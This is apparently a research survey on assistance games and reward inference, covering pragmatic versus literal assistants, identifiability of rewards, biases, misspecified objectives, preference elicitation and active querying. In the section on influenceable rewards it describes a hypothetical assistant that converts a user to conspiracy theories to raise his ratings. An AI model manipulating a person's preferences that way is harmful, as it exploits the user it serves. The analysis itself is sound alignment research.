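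One round of mutual reasoning removes the limit. In this game the pair gains 1 for each correctly placed block and loses 1 for each wrong one. Suppose the person expects a literal robot that makes some mistakes of its own, with a rationality coefficient of 1. With b = 0.2, this robot will answer a block at the side with another at the side 34 per cent of the time, and a block on top with another on top 12 per cent of the time. The person can use these probabilities to work out the expected score of each move.

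| The person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants B now has a reason to start on top, because starting at the side makes the robot more likely to add a second side block. Only people who want A would then start at the side. A pragmatic robot that has followed this reasoning, and expects a perfectly rational person, becomes certain that the person wants A when it sees a block at the side.

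The person's rationality matters a good deal. If they choose between the values in the table with β = 5, the pragmatic robot's probability for A rises from 0.2 to 0.71, which is high enough for it to build the right shape. With β = 1, the probability rises only to 0.31, so the robot builds B.

The argument also depends on the literal robot making mistakes. If it never erred, it would build B after either move, and a person who wanted B would have no reason to prefer one move to the other. If its rationality coefficient were 10, the moves would differ by 0.0025 points for that person, too little to notice. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that the human's rationality must then grow exponentially with the robot's for the signal to stay clear. Real people might still settle on the same code, but because it seems natural rather than because of this calculation.

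The paper's proof that one round is enough applies only to games that meet two conditions. A pedagogic human's best moves for one goal must never be best for another, so that each goal has its own signal. The pair must also earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The paper's algorithm checks both conditions before it returns a code. The office-supplies game fails because it has three actions for infinitely many values of θ, and at θ = 0.49 the informative action lowers the reward by 0.02. The coffee-and-tea game fails because speaking lowers the reward by 1.

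### Which mistake is worse

Milli and Dragan argue that designers should be wary of pragmatic assistants, because they may not know whether their users are teaching. They prove that in any game with a shared reward, the four possible pairs rank as follows:

[teaching human, pragmatic assistant] ≥ [teaching human, literal assistant] ≥ [human acting alone, literal assistant] ≥ [human acting alone, pragmatic assistant]

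The proof takes three steps. The pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to a teaching human, which gives the first inequality. Teaching a literal assistant is at least as good as ignoring it, since otherwise the human would not teach, and this gives the second. The literal assistant is the best response to a human acting alone, which gives the third. The result holds even if the human teaches imperfectly, as long as teaching does no worse than ignoring the assistant. Therefore, interpreting a teacher literally is never worse than interpreting a non-teacher as a teacher.

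In the block game with b = 0.2 and perfectly rational players, the average rewards are as follows.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human acting alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pedagogic human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The order matches the theorem's prediction. But the theorem compares two mismatches, and a designer cannot choose between them, because the designer picks only the column and the users determine the row. In this game, the pragmatic robot gets a higher average reward if over half of the users teach.

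Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is wrong, and so gives them more control over the outcome. The averages in the table don't show this. With the literal robot, people who want B always get the full 2 points and people who want A always get 0, whatever they do. With the pragmatic robot, anyone who knows the code can get 2. People who want B and don't know the code do worse with the pragmatic robot. Half of them start at the side, and the robot then adds a second side block, so their average drops from 2 to 1.

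This is a good argument for letting people correct the assistant, but the block game is weak evidence that pragmatic inference is the way to do it. The pragmatic robot places its block at the side whichever shape it infers, like the robot in the previous section that ignored the human. People would therefore have the same control in this game without any inference. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so their reply also leaves open how real users would behave.

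### What people do when they teach

Ho and colleagues' 2016 experiments show that people change their behaviour when they have a reason to teach. In one of them, 58 online participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal. Each of the three colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Half of the participants played only for their own points. The other half, the teachers, knew that someone would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that they would also receive the points that person earned. The teachers walked over more of the safe colours, and often went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other participants. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed no teaching, learned the rewards better from the teachers' behaviour than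 from that of the other participants.

Milli and Dragan ran both kinds of assistant on these recordings and counted how often each picked the right reward function out of eight. They took their models of the human, and the settings, from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, by Ho, Littman and colleagues. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did worse with people who were only playing than the literal one did with teachers. Unexpectedly, the pragmatic assistant also did slightly worse than the literal one with teachers, although that difference was not statistically significant. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic assistant did better than the literal one, as expected.

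Part of the explanation is that people don't all teach in the same way, or at all. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the people who were only playing, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent taught and the rest acted alone, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. The pragmatic assistant was still more accurate, so the real teachers must also have departed from the pedagogic model in ways nobody has identified.

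A more accurate model of the teacher does not always help the pragmatic assistant infer rewards. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but the assistant inferred the rewards no better. They show that this can happen with a small example that has two possible objectives, three actions and nine observations. One model gives the nine observed actions four times the probability that the other does. But it gives the ambiguous middle action the same probability under both objectives, although that action occurs once under the first and twice under the second. When used to infer the objectives from the actions, the better predictor gives the nine true objectives a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the worse one.

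Experiments with human observers also suggest that the teacher's effort matters more than the learner's interpretation. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), people watched the same recordings and judged which colours were safe. Watching a teacher multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5, while believing that the person was trying to communicate multiplied them by about 1.14. The experimenters found no sign that this belief was less useful when it was false. That is some evidence against Milli and Dragan's worry, although human observers' inferences may be more cautious than the pragmatic model's. In another experiment, about how certain tiles worked, watching a teacher more than doubled the odds, and the observer's belief about the teacher's intentions made no difference.

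### Choosing without knowing one's users

If a designer can estimate the four payoffs, the choice between the two assistants depends on how many users teach. Let the loss be what a pragmatic assistant forfeits, compared with a literal one, when the human acts alone. Let the gain be what it adds when the human teaches. The pragmatic assistant is better on average if the share of teachers exceeds

loss ÷ (loss + gain)

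In the block game both are 0.4, so the threshold is one half. In practice the gain is hard to know. Milli and Dragan's results suggest that it can be zero or negative even when people are trying to teach, and in that case the pragmatic assistant would not be justified even if everyone were a teacher.

A literal assistant with a cautious β is therefore the safer starting point for an unfamiliar group of users. The designer can then encourage the users to teach, for instance by telling them that the assistant learns from what they do and showing them what it has inferred. This is close to Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers make robots easier to teach. Encouraging users to teach does not help the person who wants A and has no move that will convince the robot. A designer can look for such cases in advance by checking, for each θ, whether any human action would lead a literal assistant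 to the right response. If none would, the person needs another way to communicate, such as a button that stops the assistant or a chance to say what they want.

A pragmatic assistant is easier to justify when people communicate through settled conventions. Language is the main example, since speakers routinely leave out what they expect the listener to work out. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, 2024) presents an assistant that infers a person's goal from their actions and an ambiguous instruction, treating the instruction as part of a joint plan. In two simulated settings, it was more accurate and more helpful than an assistant that followed instructions literally, and its inferences closely matched those of human raters.

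An assistant can also infer whether a person is trying to teach it. Ho and colleagues' 2020 paper includes a model observer that infers both the rewards and whether the person means to inform it. The model learned more from teachers and gave a higher probability of teaching to people who were teaching, but the estimated difference was only 0.09 in the coloured-tile experiment. A simpler version, in *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), starts out literal and becomes pragmatic after the tutor makes five surprising choices in a row, such as avoiding purple balls when most of the balls are purple. This rule will sometimes misclassify a systematic bias as teaching.

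A designer can test both assistants on people whose objectives are already known. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from behaviour alone. A model that predicts actions well can still recover the wrong objective, as the example with nine observations shows. The designer could give a few dozen users objectives to pursue, tell half of them that an assistant is learning from them, run both assistants on the recordings, and count how often each one recovers the objective.

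## When the evidence cannot settle the objective

A designer can test an assistant on people whose objectives are known, but a new user's behaviour may still not identify a single θ. Several reward functions may predict the same behaviour, or the assistant may not know how the person's biases distort their choices. The designer may have left the true objective out of the range the assistant considers, or the person may not have a settled objective. More data solves some of these problems, but in the other cases it only makes the assistant more confident, so the designer needs to know which problem is present.

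### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

Suppose an office drinks machine gives coffee from its left tap and tea from its right, and a person nearly always uses the left one. They may value coffee at 10 and tea at 0. Or they may not care what they drink, but value using the left tap at 10 and the right at 0 because the right one drips. Under both reward functions the left tap is better by 10, so the Boltzmann model predicts the same choices, and watching the person pour a thousand more cups would not show which function is correct. But if somebody swaps the supply lines, an assistant fetching the drink should use the right tap under the first reward function and the left tap under the second.

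This is an example of potential shaping, which takes any function Φ that gives each state a number and adds Φ(s) − γ × [the expected Φ of the next state] to the reward for each action in state s. Boltzmann behaviour stays the same. In the example, setting Φ to −10 for having coffee and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 1, moves the reward of 10 from the coffee to the tap. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, in general, behaviour determines the reward only up to changes of this kind, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also does not determine the rewards of situations the person never reaches. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) notes that demonstrations show which action someone prefers in a state but not how good the state is.

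A reward of zero everywhere is easier to rule out. It fits any behaviour if we assume people act optimally, but under a Boltzmann model, a person with no preferences would choose at random. A long run of cups from the left tap is therefore strong evidence against a zero reward.

The assistant can watch what the person does after the swap to tell whether coffee or the tap explains their behavior. The designer can also allow rewards for states but not for actions, which leaves coffee as the only explanation. That assumption would be wrong for someone who hates the dripping tap.

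The ambiguity matters only if the best action differs between the remaining reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure this by finding the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over all the reward functions that fit the evidence. Before the swap, that loss is zero because the left tap is the best choice either way. After the swap, choosing either tap could lose 10, so the assistant does best by tossing a coin, which guarantees an expected loss of 5. Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward function that fits and act as if it were true, without estimating how much reward this could lose.

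Some large applications resemble the machine before the swap. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps system that inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved its measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The system recommends the same kind of journey it learned from. Economists who estimated Danish car buyers' preferences had a harder task, because they wanted to predict the effect of tax rates that Denmark had never tried. An assistant can create this difficulty for itself, because, as *The Specification Trap* points out, a reward function inferred in one environment may no longer apply once the system has changed that environment.

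### Telling preferences from biases

So far the assistant has known how the person turns preferences into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), such as buying biscuits on every shopping trip.

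| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Buys biscuits whatever the reward function is | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Buy biscuits every time |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Never buy biscuits |
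| Gives in to temptation | A little for taste, more for health | Help the person to resist |

The first three rows are Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, and the last is the kind of explanation a friend might give. All four perfectly predict what the person does with the biscuits. Watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments would in principle settle the question about the taps, but it does not help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits if it is paired with a strange enough planner.

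Choosing the simplest explanation would probably not lead to a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function gives the person's policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the degenerate pairs. In a reasonable programming language, the degenerate pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest pair that fits. A realistic pair is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

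That last step is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, but the problem remains without it. Reversing the sign of the reward function, and having the planner reverse it back, gives a pair of almost the same length that predicts the same behaviour, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. With no assumptions about the planner, any policy the assistant follows has at least half the largest regret possible under some reward function.

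To make inference possible, the designer has to add normative assumptions (Armstrong and Mindermann's term) about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, and with a positive β it excludes the anti-greedy planner, but it also excludes systematic errors. A designer could instead measure people's biases on tasks with known objectives and assume they have the same biases on other tasks.

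Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Buying biscuits out of habit then makes sense as a way to avoid planning every trip, and a shopping list written on a quiet evening is better evidence of what the person wants. They claim only that this assumption may avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier considered the idea, but thought it extremely difficult to put into practice and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The idea excludes absurd planners, but giving more weight to careful decisions is itself a normative assumption.

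A wrong assumption about how people make decisions may go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the method still yields a well-defined reward function when its model of decision-making is wrong, but this function may not be the person's own. Mistaken beliefs cause the same problem as biases. For example, the shopper may think the biscuits are healthy. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis to beliefs, examining what an agent might do in new conditions when its behaviour does not fully reveal its model of the world.

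### When the true objective is missing from the range

An assistant that gives the true objective a probability of zero can never learn it, but it may be able to notice that something is missing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup past a person, who pushes the arm away because it is too close. The robot's only feature is height above the table, so it cannot represent distance from people. The push happens to lower the arm slightly, so an ordinary learner concludes that the person wants the cup nearer the table.

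Bobu and colleagues have the robot check whether the push was an efficient way to ask for that. The robot computes the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

estimated β = k ÷ [2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of joints the person can act on, which is seven for this arm. If the push has a squared size of 4.1 and 4.0 would have been enough to change the height, the estimate is 35, so the person probably meant to change the height. If 0.6 would have been enough, the estimate is 1, and the person probably meant to change something else. The robot converts the estimate into a probability that the push was meant to change a feature it knows, and learns less from the push when that probability is low.

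To test the estimate, experimenters had twelve people push a robot arm to correct its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They then ran the method on the recordings with different features removed from the robot's list. Estimates of β were significantly higher when the list included the feature that the person meant to correct. When that feature was missing, the pushes still changed the other features enough to mislead an ordinary learner.

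*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the method to demonstrations. The method greatly reduces unintended learning, but the robot still does not find out what the person wanted. For that, somebody has to add the missing feature or the robot has to ask.

The check can also miss a problem. Suppose the person in the office-supplies game wants only red items, and only the paperclips are red on some days and only the staples on others. The person then alternates between making two paperclips and two staples. At θ = 0.5, all three actions are worth the same, so the model gives each a probability of one third, whatever β is. The assistant settles near θ = 0.5 and has no reason to lower β. The only sign of trouble is that the person never makes one of each. At θ = 0.5, the probability of this happening over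 eight rounds is about 4 per cent. A designer who compared the choices with facts outside the model, such as colour, would see the pattern at once.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats the learned reward as imperfect and uses the system's uncertainty as a sign that the reward may be wrong. This helps if the candidate reward functions disagree, but not if they all leave out colour and agree.

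The model of behaviour can also cause a poor fit, even if the range of objectives is wide enough. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft study, simulated humans who pursued the reward nearly optimally built houses faster than real people and were poor predictors of what real people did. A model trained to imitate people predicted their actions better when it could use their earlier actions. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested each assistant with human models it had not trained with, which is a useful check on how much an assistant depends on one model of its users.

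### Wants that are still forming

Someone trying different ways to organise a desk may not yet know which they prefer. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as a repeated choice between options with unknown average rewards. In each round the human suggests an option, and the robot chooses either that option or another. The human sees the resulting reward, while the robot sees only the suggestions.

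If the human already knows the options and errs only at random, the robot can choose whatever the human has suggested most often. Its expected loss of reward stays finite, however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail badly with someone who is still learning. Suppose a person tries a new café once, on a bad day, and goes back to the usual one. A robot that always books the most frequent choice will keep booking the usual café, so the person never finds out that the new one is better.

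In a variant where the robot either acts or lets the human act, a robot that modeled the human's learning first tried the options on the human's behalf, then watched what the human chose, and finally kept to the option that seemed best. It explored this way only if it had been trained with a human who was learning.

Chan and colleagues simulated 50-round games in which a robot helped a learner choose among four options. When the robot had the right model of a learner who usually picked the best option so far, it raised the total reward by 2.13. When it assumed that this learner already knew how good each option was, it lowered the reward by 3.95. The easiest learner to help repeated an option after a success and switched after a failure. This strategy does poorly alone, but it lets the robot infer the result of every round from the learner's choices. With help, its regret was 3.5, close to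 the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

In practice, a designer will not know exactly how users learn. The robot trained with the learner who usually picked the best option so far also helped the other three imperfect learners, by 0.33 to 1.76. That makes it a reasonable default, though all the humans in these experiments were simulated.

### Wants that the assistant can change

In the café example, the person's tastes stay the same while their knowledge improves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose reward function changes, partly because of what the assistant does. In one example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first round at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further round at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, ten rounds score −100 + 9 ×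 100 = 800. An assistant that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on his reward function at the time, will therefore convert him.

Using Bob's initial reward function would prevent this, but that objective fails in another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he comes to dislike, with a reward of −10 per step, and keeps him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a fault in each.

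| Reward function that scores each step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The person's current one | The assistant converts Bob |
| The one they end up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The one they start with | The assistant resists later changes of mind and traps Derek |
| Those they would have had without the assistant | It gives up on helping people to improve their wants, and can still trap Derek |
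| The current one, with any influence on the person's wants forbidden | Often only inaction is allowed |
| The current one, looking one step ahead | Clickbait pays off now and costs trust later |
| One that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| All of them, with each at least as satisfied as under inaction | Often only inaction is allowed |

Recommendation systems that maximise engagement over time resemble the first row, and language models trained on people's ratings of finished answers resemble the second.

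Carroll and colleagues assume that the assistant already knows all the reward functions and how they change, so better knowledge of Bob would not solve the problem. The numbers also don't show whether the influence is acceptable. If the assistant were introducing Bob to opera, the same numbers might seem like a reason to do it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that whether a system satisfies expressed preferences does not show whether it respects people or shapes what they want. The designer has to decide which changes are legitimate, or limit the assistant to actions that nobody's earlier or later self would object to.

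### Choosing under the uncertainty that remains

Suppose an assistant has to tidy the papers in an office and cannot reach the owner. It has three hypotheses about what the owner wants, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Action | A clear desk (0.5) | Piles left in place (0.3) | Every paper within reach (0.2) | Average | Worst reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shred the old papers | 20 | 0 | −8 | **8.4** | −8 | 12 |
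| Box them in the cellar | 12 | 2 | 0 | 6.6 | 0 | **8** |
| Stack them on a corner of the desk | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | **4** | 16 |
| Label the piles where they lie | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3.7 | 2 | 18 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2.7 | 1 | 19 |

An assistant that maximises average reward shreds the papers, while one that guards against the worst reward stacks them. Lazzati and Metelli's approach minimises the largest regret, where regret is the gap between an action's reward and the best reward possible under the same hypothesis. An assistant that follows this approach and has to pick a single action uses the cellar. Labelling is the only action better than doing nothing under every hypothesis, so only it meets Carroll and colleagues' condition.

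The rules also depend on different things that behaviour may not reveal. Adding a constant to a reward function never changes what a person does, but it can change which action has the best worst case. If every number in the second column were 10 lower, stacking would score −6 at worst and labelling −3, so the cautious assistant would label the piles instead. The other three rules would still give the same answers.

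The average depends on how strongly the owner cares under each hypothesis, which cannot be inferred from behaviour unless β is known. If every number in the third column were three times as large, the cellar would have the highest average, at 6.6 compared with 5.2 for shredding. The largest regret also depends on scale, but the test against doing nothing does not, because multiplying a column by a positive number never changes which actions are better than doing nothing.

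The three cautious rules ignore probabilities, so a far-fetched hypothesis counts as much as a likely one. They are also little help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If the hypotheses include both a reward function and its negative, any action that beats inaction under one is worse than inaction under the other. The designer has to exclude absurd hypotheses before applying any of these rules.

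Averaging requires probabilities that have some basis. As in the coffee-and-tea game, it also leaves out the value of evidence still to come. If the owner will be back in an hour, shredding looks much worse than it does in the table, because it is the only action nobody can undo.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should not aim to satisfy a person's preferences. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, so a list of choices without the reasons is a poor guide to new situations. The owner may be keeping the papers because of a promise to a colleague. A reward that depends only on the current state cannot represent this reason unless the state records the promise.

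People also have no ranking for some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not be indifferent between them, in which case adding a small payment to one option would not settle the choice. Berlin's argument about incommensurable values concerns choices like this.

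Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning an assistant with standards for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant would still learn what its user prefers, but it would also help the user make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, and it might refuse to harm others. They observe that training on human ratings already works partly this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

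Defenders of assistance games can accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that reward functions suit narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people are willing to trade one value against another. The good assistant they describe is also uncertain about what its user wants, and they cite the original CIRL paper for this idea. And if θ encodes what one would like the system to do, as Hadfield-Menell suggests, it can include standards of conduct as well as personal tastes. But a single reward function still has to rank every pair of options, so this reply does not resolve the example of the two countries.

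Other critics of preferences doubt that negotiation is enough. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current training methods, even those meant to represent many points of view, treat preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) warns that people with harmful values may negotiate harmful standards, and proposes a minimum standard that no negotiation can override.

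A minimum of this kind would change the decision about the papers. If the assistant may never destroy something its owner might want back, it cannot shred them, whatever the probabilities. To choose among its four other actions, it still needs a belief about what the owner wants.

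## Deciding when to ask and what to ask

If the assistant can reach the owner of the papers by phone, it can also ask. If the owner answers truthfully, the assistant would earn 20 by shredding for someone who wants a clear desk, 7 by labelling the piles for someone who wants them left in place, and 4 by stacking for someone who wants every paper within reach. The average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 12.9, compared with 8.4 for shredding without asking. The call is worth making if the inconvenience to the owner is less than 4.5.

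### The value of a question

The value of a question is the expected reward of acting after the answer, minus the expected reward of acting now:

V(q) = [average over answers of the best expected reward given that answer] − [best expected reward now]

Suppose an assistant must choose between A and B. It assigns probability 0.7 to the person wanting A, and the right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. If it acts now, it should choose A, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

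| | Expected reward | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4 | |
| Ask, and get an answer that is always right | 10 | 6 |
| Ask, and get an answer that is right 80% of the time | 6 | 2 |
| Ask, and get an answer that is right 65% of the time | 4 | 0 |

In the third row, an answer of "B" raises the probability of B from 0.3 to 0.63, so the assistant should follow the answer whatever it is. It is then right eight times in ten, and the question is worth asking only if asking it reduces the payoff by less than 2. In the last row, an answer of "B" raises the probability only to 0.44, so the assistant still chooses A.

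*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that the information in an answer cannot have positive value unless the answer changes the assistant's belief, what it has permission to do, or the value of its later actions. Permission matters separately from belief because an assistant may be sure that someone wants a train ticket and still need their approval to spend the money.

A question that is worthless alone can still be worth asking as the first of two. Suppose the assistant can ask two different questions, each answered correctly 65 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If both answers point to B, the probability of B rises to about 0.6 and the assistant should switch. The pair is worth 0.82, but an assistant that considers only one question at a time would never ask the first.

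Many systems use a simpler rule and ask until they reach a set level of confidence, such as 90 per cent. In this example, 90 per cent is the right threshold if answers are always correct and each question reduces the reward by 2. If the wrong choice earned 9 instead of losing 10, a perfect answer would add only 0.3 at the same belief, so the assistant should not ask. *Value of Information* (2026) criticises existing methods for ignoring such differences in stakes. Its method picks the question with the highest value minus the penalty for asking, and stops when that difference is not positive for any question.

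### Acting first and being corrected

So far the assistant's choice has been final. Suppose instead that the person can reverse a wrong choice by correcting the assistant, which costs 2, while answering a question costs 1. Asking first earns 10 − 1 = 9. Acting first needs a correction only three times in ten, so it earns 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4. In general, acting first is better if

[probability of a wrong choice] × [cost of a correction] < [cost of a question]

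This holds only if people notice mistakes and can undo them. If the person overlooks half of the wrong choices, acting first earns 6.7. If the assistant shreds the papers, the person can't undo the mistake.

### Forms of question

An agent can ask a question without using words. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses one model for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and switching a robot off. In each case, the person chooses from a set of options, some of which may be implicit.

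The number of options limits how much the assistant can learn from a person's choice. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, where one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. A comparison between two options therefore gives at most one bit, while a demonstration on a map with 64 possible routes can give up to six.

| Form | What the assistant can learn | What it asks of the person |
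|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two options | At most one bit | Look at both and pick one |
| Demonstration | Often many bits, some of them unnecessary | Be able to do the task, and do it |
| Correction | What was wrong with one plan, and perhaps with similar plans | Notice the mistake and respond |
| Open question in words | Several preferences at once, including ones the designer never listed | Work out an answer and express it |

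Learning θ one bit at a time is slow when θ is complicated. If all 10⁴⁰⁰ house plans in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game were equally likely, an assistant would need more than 1,300 perfectly chosen comparisons to find the right one. A correction can be far more efficient. When Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant built the walls of a house too tall, the player broke one block. Because the assistant already knew a good deal about houses, it worked out the correct height from this and removed the other excess blocks.

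Demonstrations have the opposite problem. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2020) notes that they take significant effort and may contain more information than the assistant needs. People also often have to provide them before training begins, when they know least about what would help. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) adds that good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics, since a person may be unable to steer a robot arm well. It combines demonstrations with comparisons. A few demonstrations can narrow the range of plausible rewards, and comparisons can then resolve the remaining uncertainty.

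An open question is the only form in the table that lets a person directly name something the designer left out. The person who pushed the robot arm away in the previous section could say "keep the cup away from me", which would help if the robot can turn the words into a new feature.

### Choosing the comparison

Because comparisons are easy to answer, much of the research has tried to learn more from each one. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for a simulated driving task in which a person sees two possible manoeuvres and says which is better. The system constructs both manoeuvres within the limits of how the car can move, choosing the pair whose answer should rule out the largest volume of possible reward functions. In simulation, this found the desired reward faster than asking without this selection rule or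 choosing without constructing new manoeuvres. Sadigh and colleagues then tested the method with real people.

Computing the best next question takes time, and the person has to wait. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) therefore generates several questions at once, using approximations that keep both the number of questions and the computing time low. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) considers how easily people can answer, which affects how much their answers reveal as well as how much effort they take. In the office-supplies game, someone with θ = 0.26 values three paperclips at 0.78 and one staple at 0.74. If β is 1, they choose the paperclips 51 per cent of the time, so their answer is nearly random.

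A question can rule out a large volume of possible values of θ without improving the assistant's decision. Suppose the assistant in the office-supplies game can ask questions before making its batch, and the person answers perfectly. Without asking, it makes 50 of each item and earns a reward of 50. If it asks whether a paperclip or a staple is worth more, it can make 90 of the preferred item and earn 67.5 on average, a gain of 17.5. Learning θ exactly would add only another 0.28.

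Say the person prefers staples, so θ is below 0.5. The assistant is considering two further questions.

| Question | Where it divides the range | Information | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three paperclips or one staple? | θ = 1/4 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Five paperclips or four staples? | θ = 4/9 | 0.5 bits | 0.28 |

The assistant makes 90 staples whatever the answer to the first question, so asking it is no use. The second question can reveal that θ lies between 4/9 and 1/2, where the mixed batch is better. An assistant that chooses questions to maximise volume removed, or information gained, would still ask the first.

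But the first question may become the useful one if the task changes. If the assistant could make only 90 paperclips or 30 staples, its choice would depend on whether θ is above 1/4. Sadigh and colleagues wanted a reward function that would work beyond the situations seen in training. Removing volume is a reasonable substitute for the value of a question when the assistant does not yet know which decisions it will face, but a poor one when it is about to make a particular decision. Comparisons can also be between plans, predictions or goals, which matters most when two agents disagree.

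### Learning by changing what the person faces

An assistant can also learn by acting and watching how the person responds. For example, it could swap the supply lines on the office drinks machine to find out whether the person wants coffee or the left tap.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies this kind of learning in a repeated game. At the start of each episode, the assistant commits to a policy. The person, who knows the reward that the two share, sees this policy and then chooses their own. Each assistant policy creates a different environment for the person, so the assistant in effect designs the situations in which it observes the person.

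In the Maze-Maker game, a person and an assistant control a cart on a 7 × 7 grid. Only the person knows where the three rewards, worth 1, 2 and 3, are. At each step the assistant unlocks two of the four doors around the cart, and the person tries to move it. The person's route depends on both the maze and the rewards, so the assistant can get different clues about the rewards from different mazes. It would learn very little from a maze with only one way out of each cell, because the person would have to go that way wherever the rewards were.

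Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the person's response to one well-chosen policy can identify the reward function, provided the person responds optimally and the assistant can create any environment. The reward function is identified up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, neither of which affects what the pair should do. The assistant does not know the right policy in advance, but it can check any candidate reward function in a single episode.

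The power to create any environment is a very strong assumption, as the paper acknowledges. Its practical algorithm needs less. After each episode, the assistant

1. writes down the constraints that the person's response places on the reward function,
2. picks at random a reward function that satisfies all the constraints so far, and
3. plays the best policy for that reward function in the next episode.

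If the assistant's guess about what the person wants is wrong, the person's response may contradict it and rule it out. The average regret falls to zero if every harmful guess can be ruled out this way. The assistant tries to help in every episode and never sets one aside for asking, so while it learns, it loses reward when its guess is wrong.

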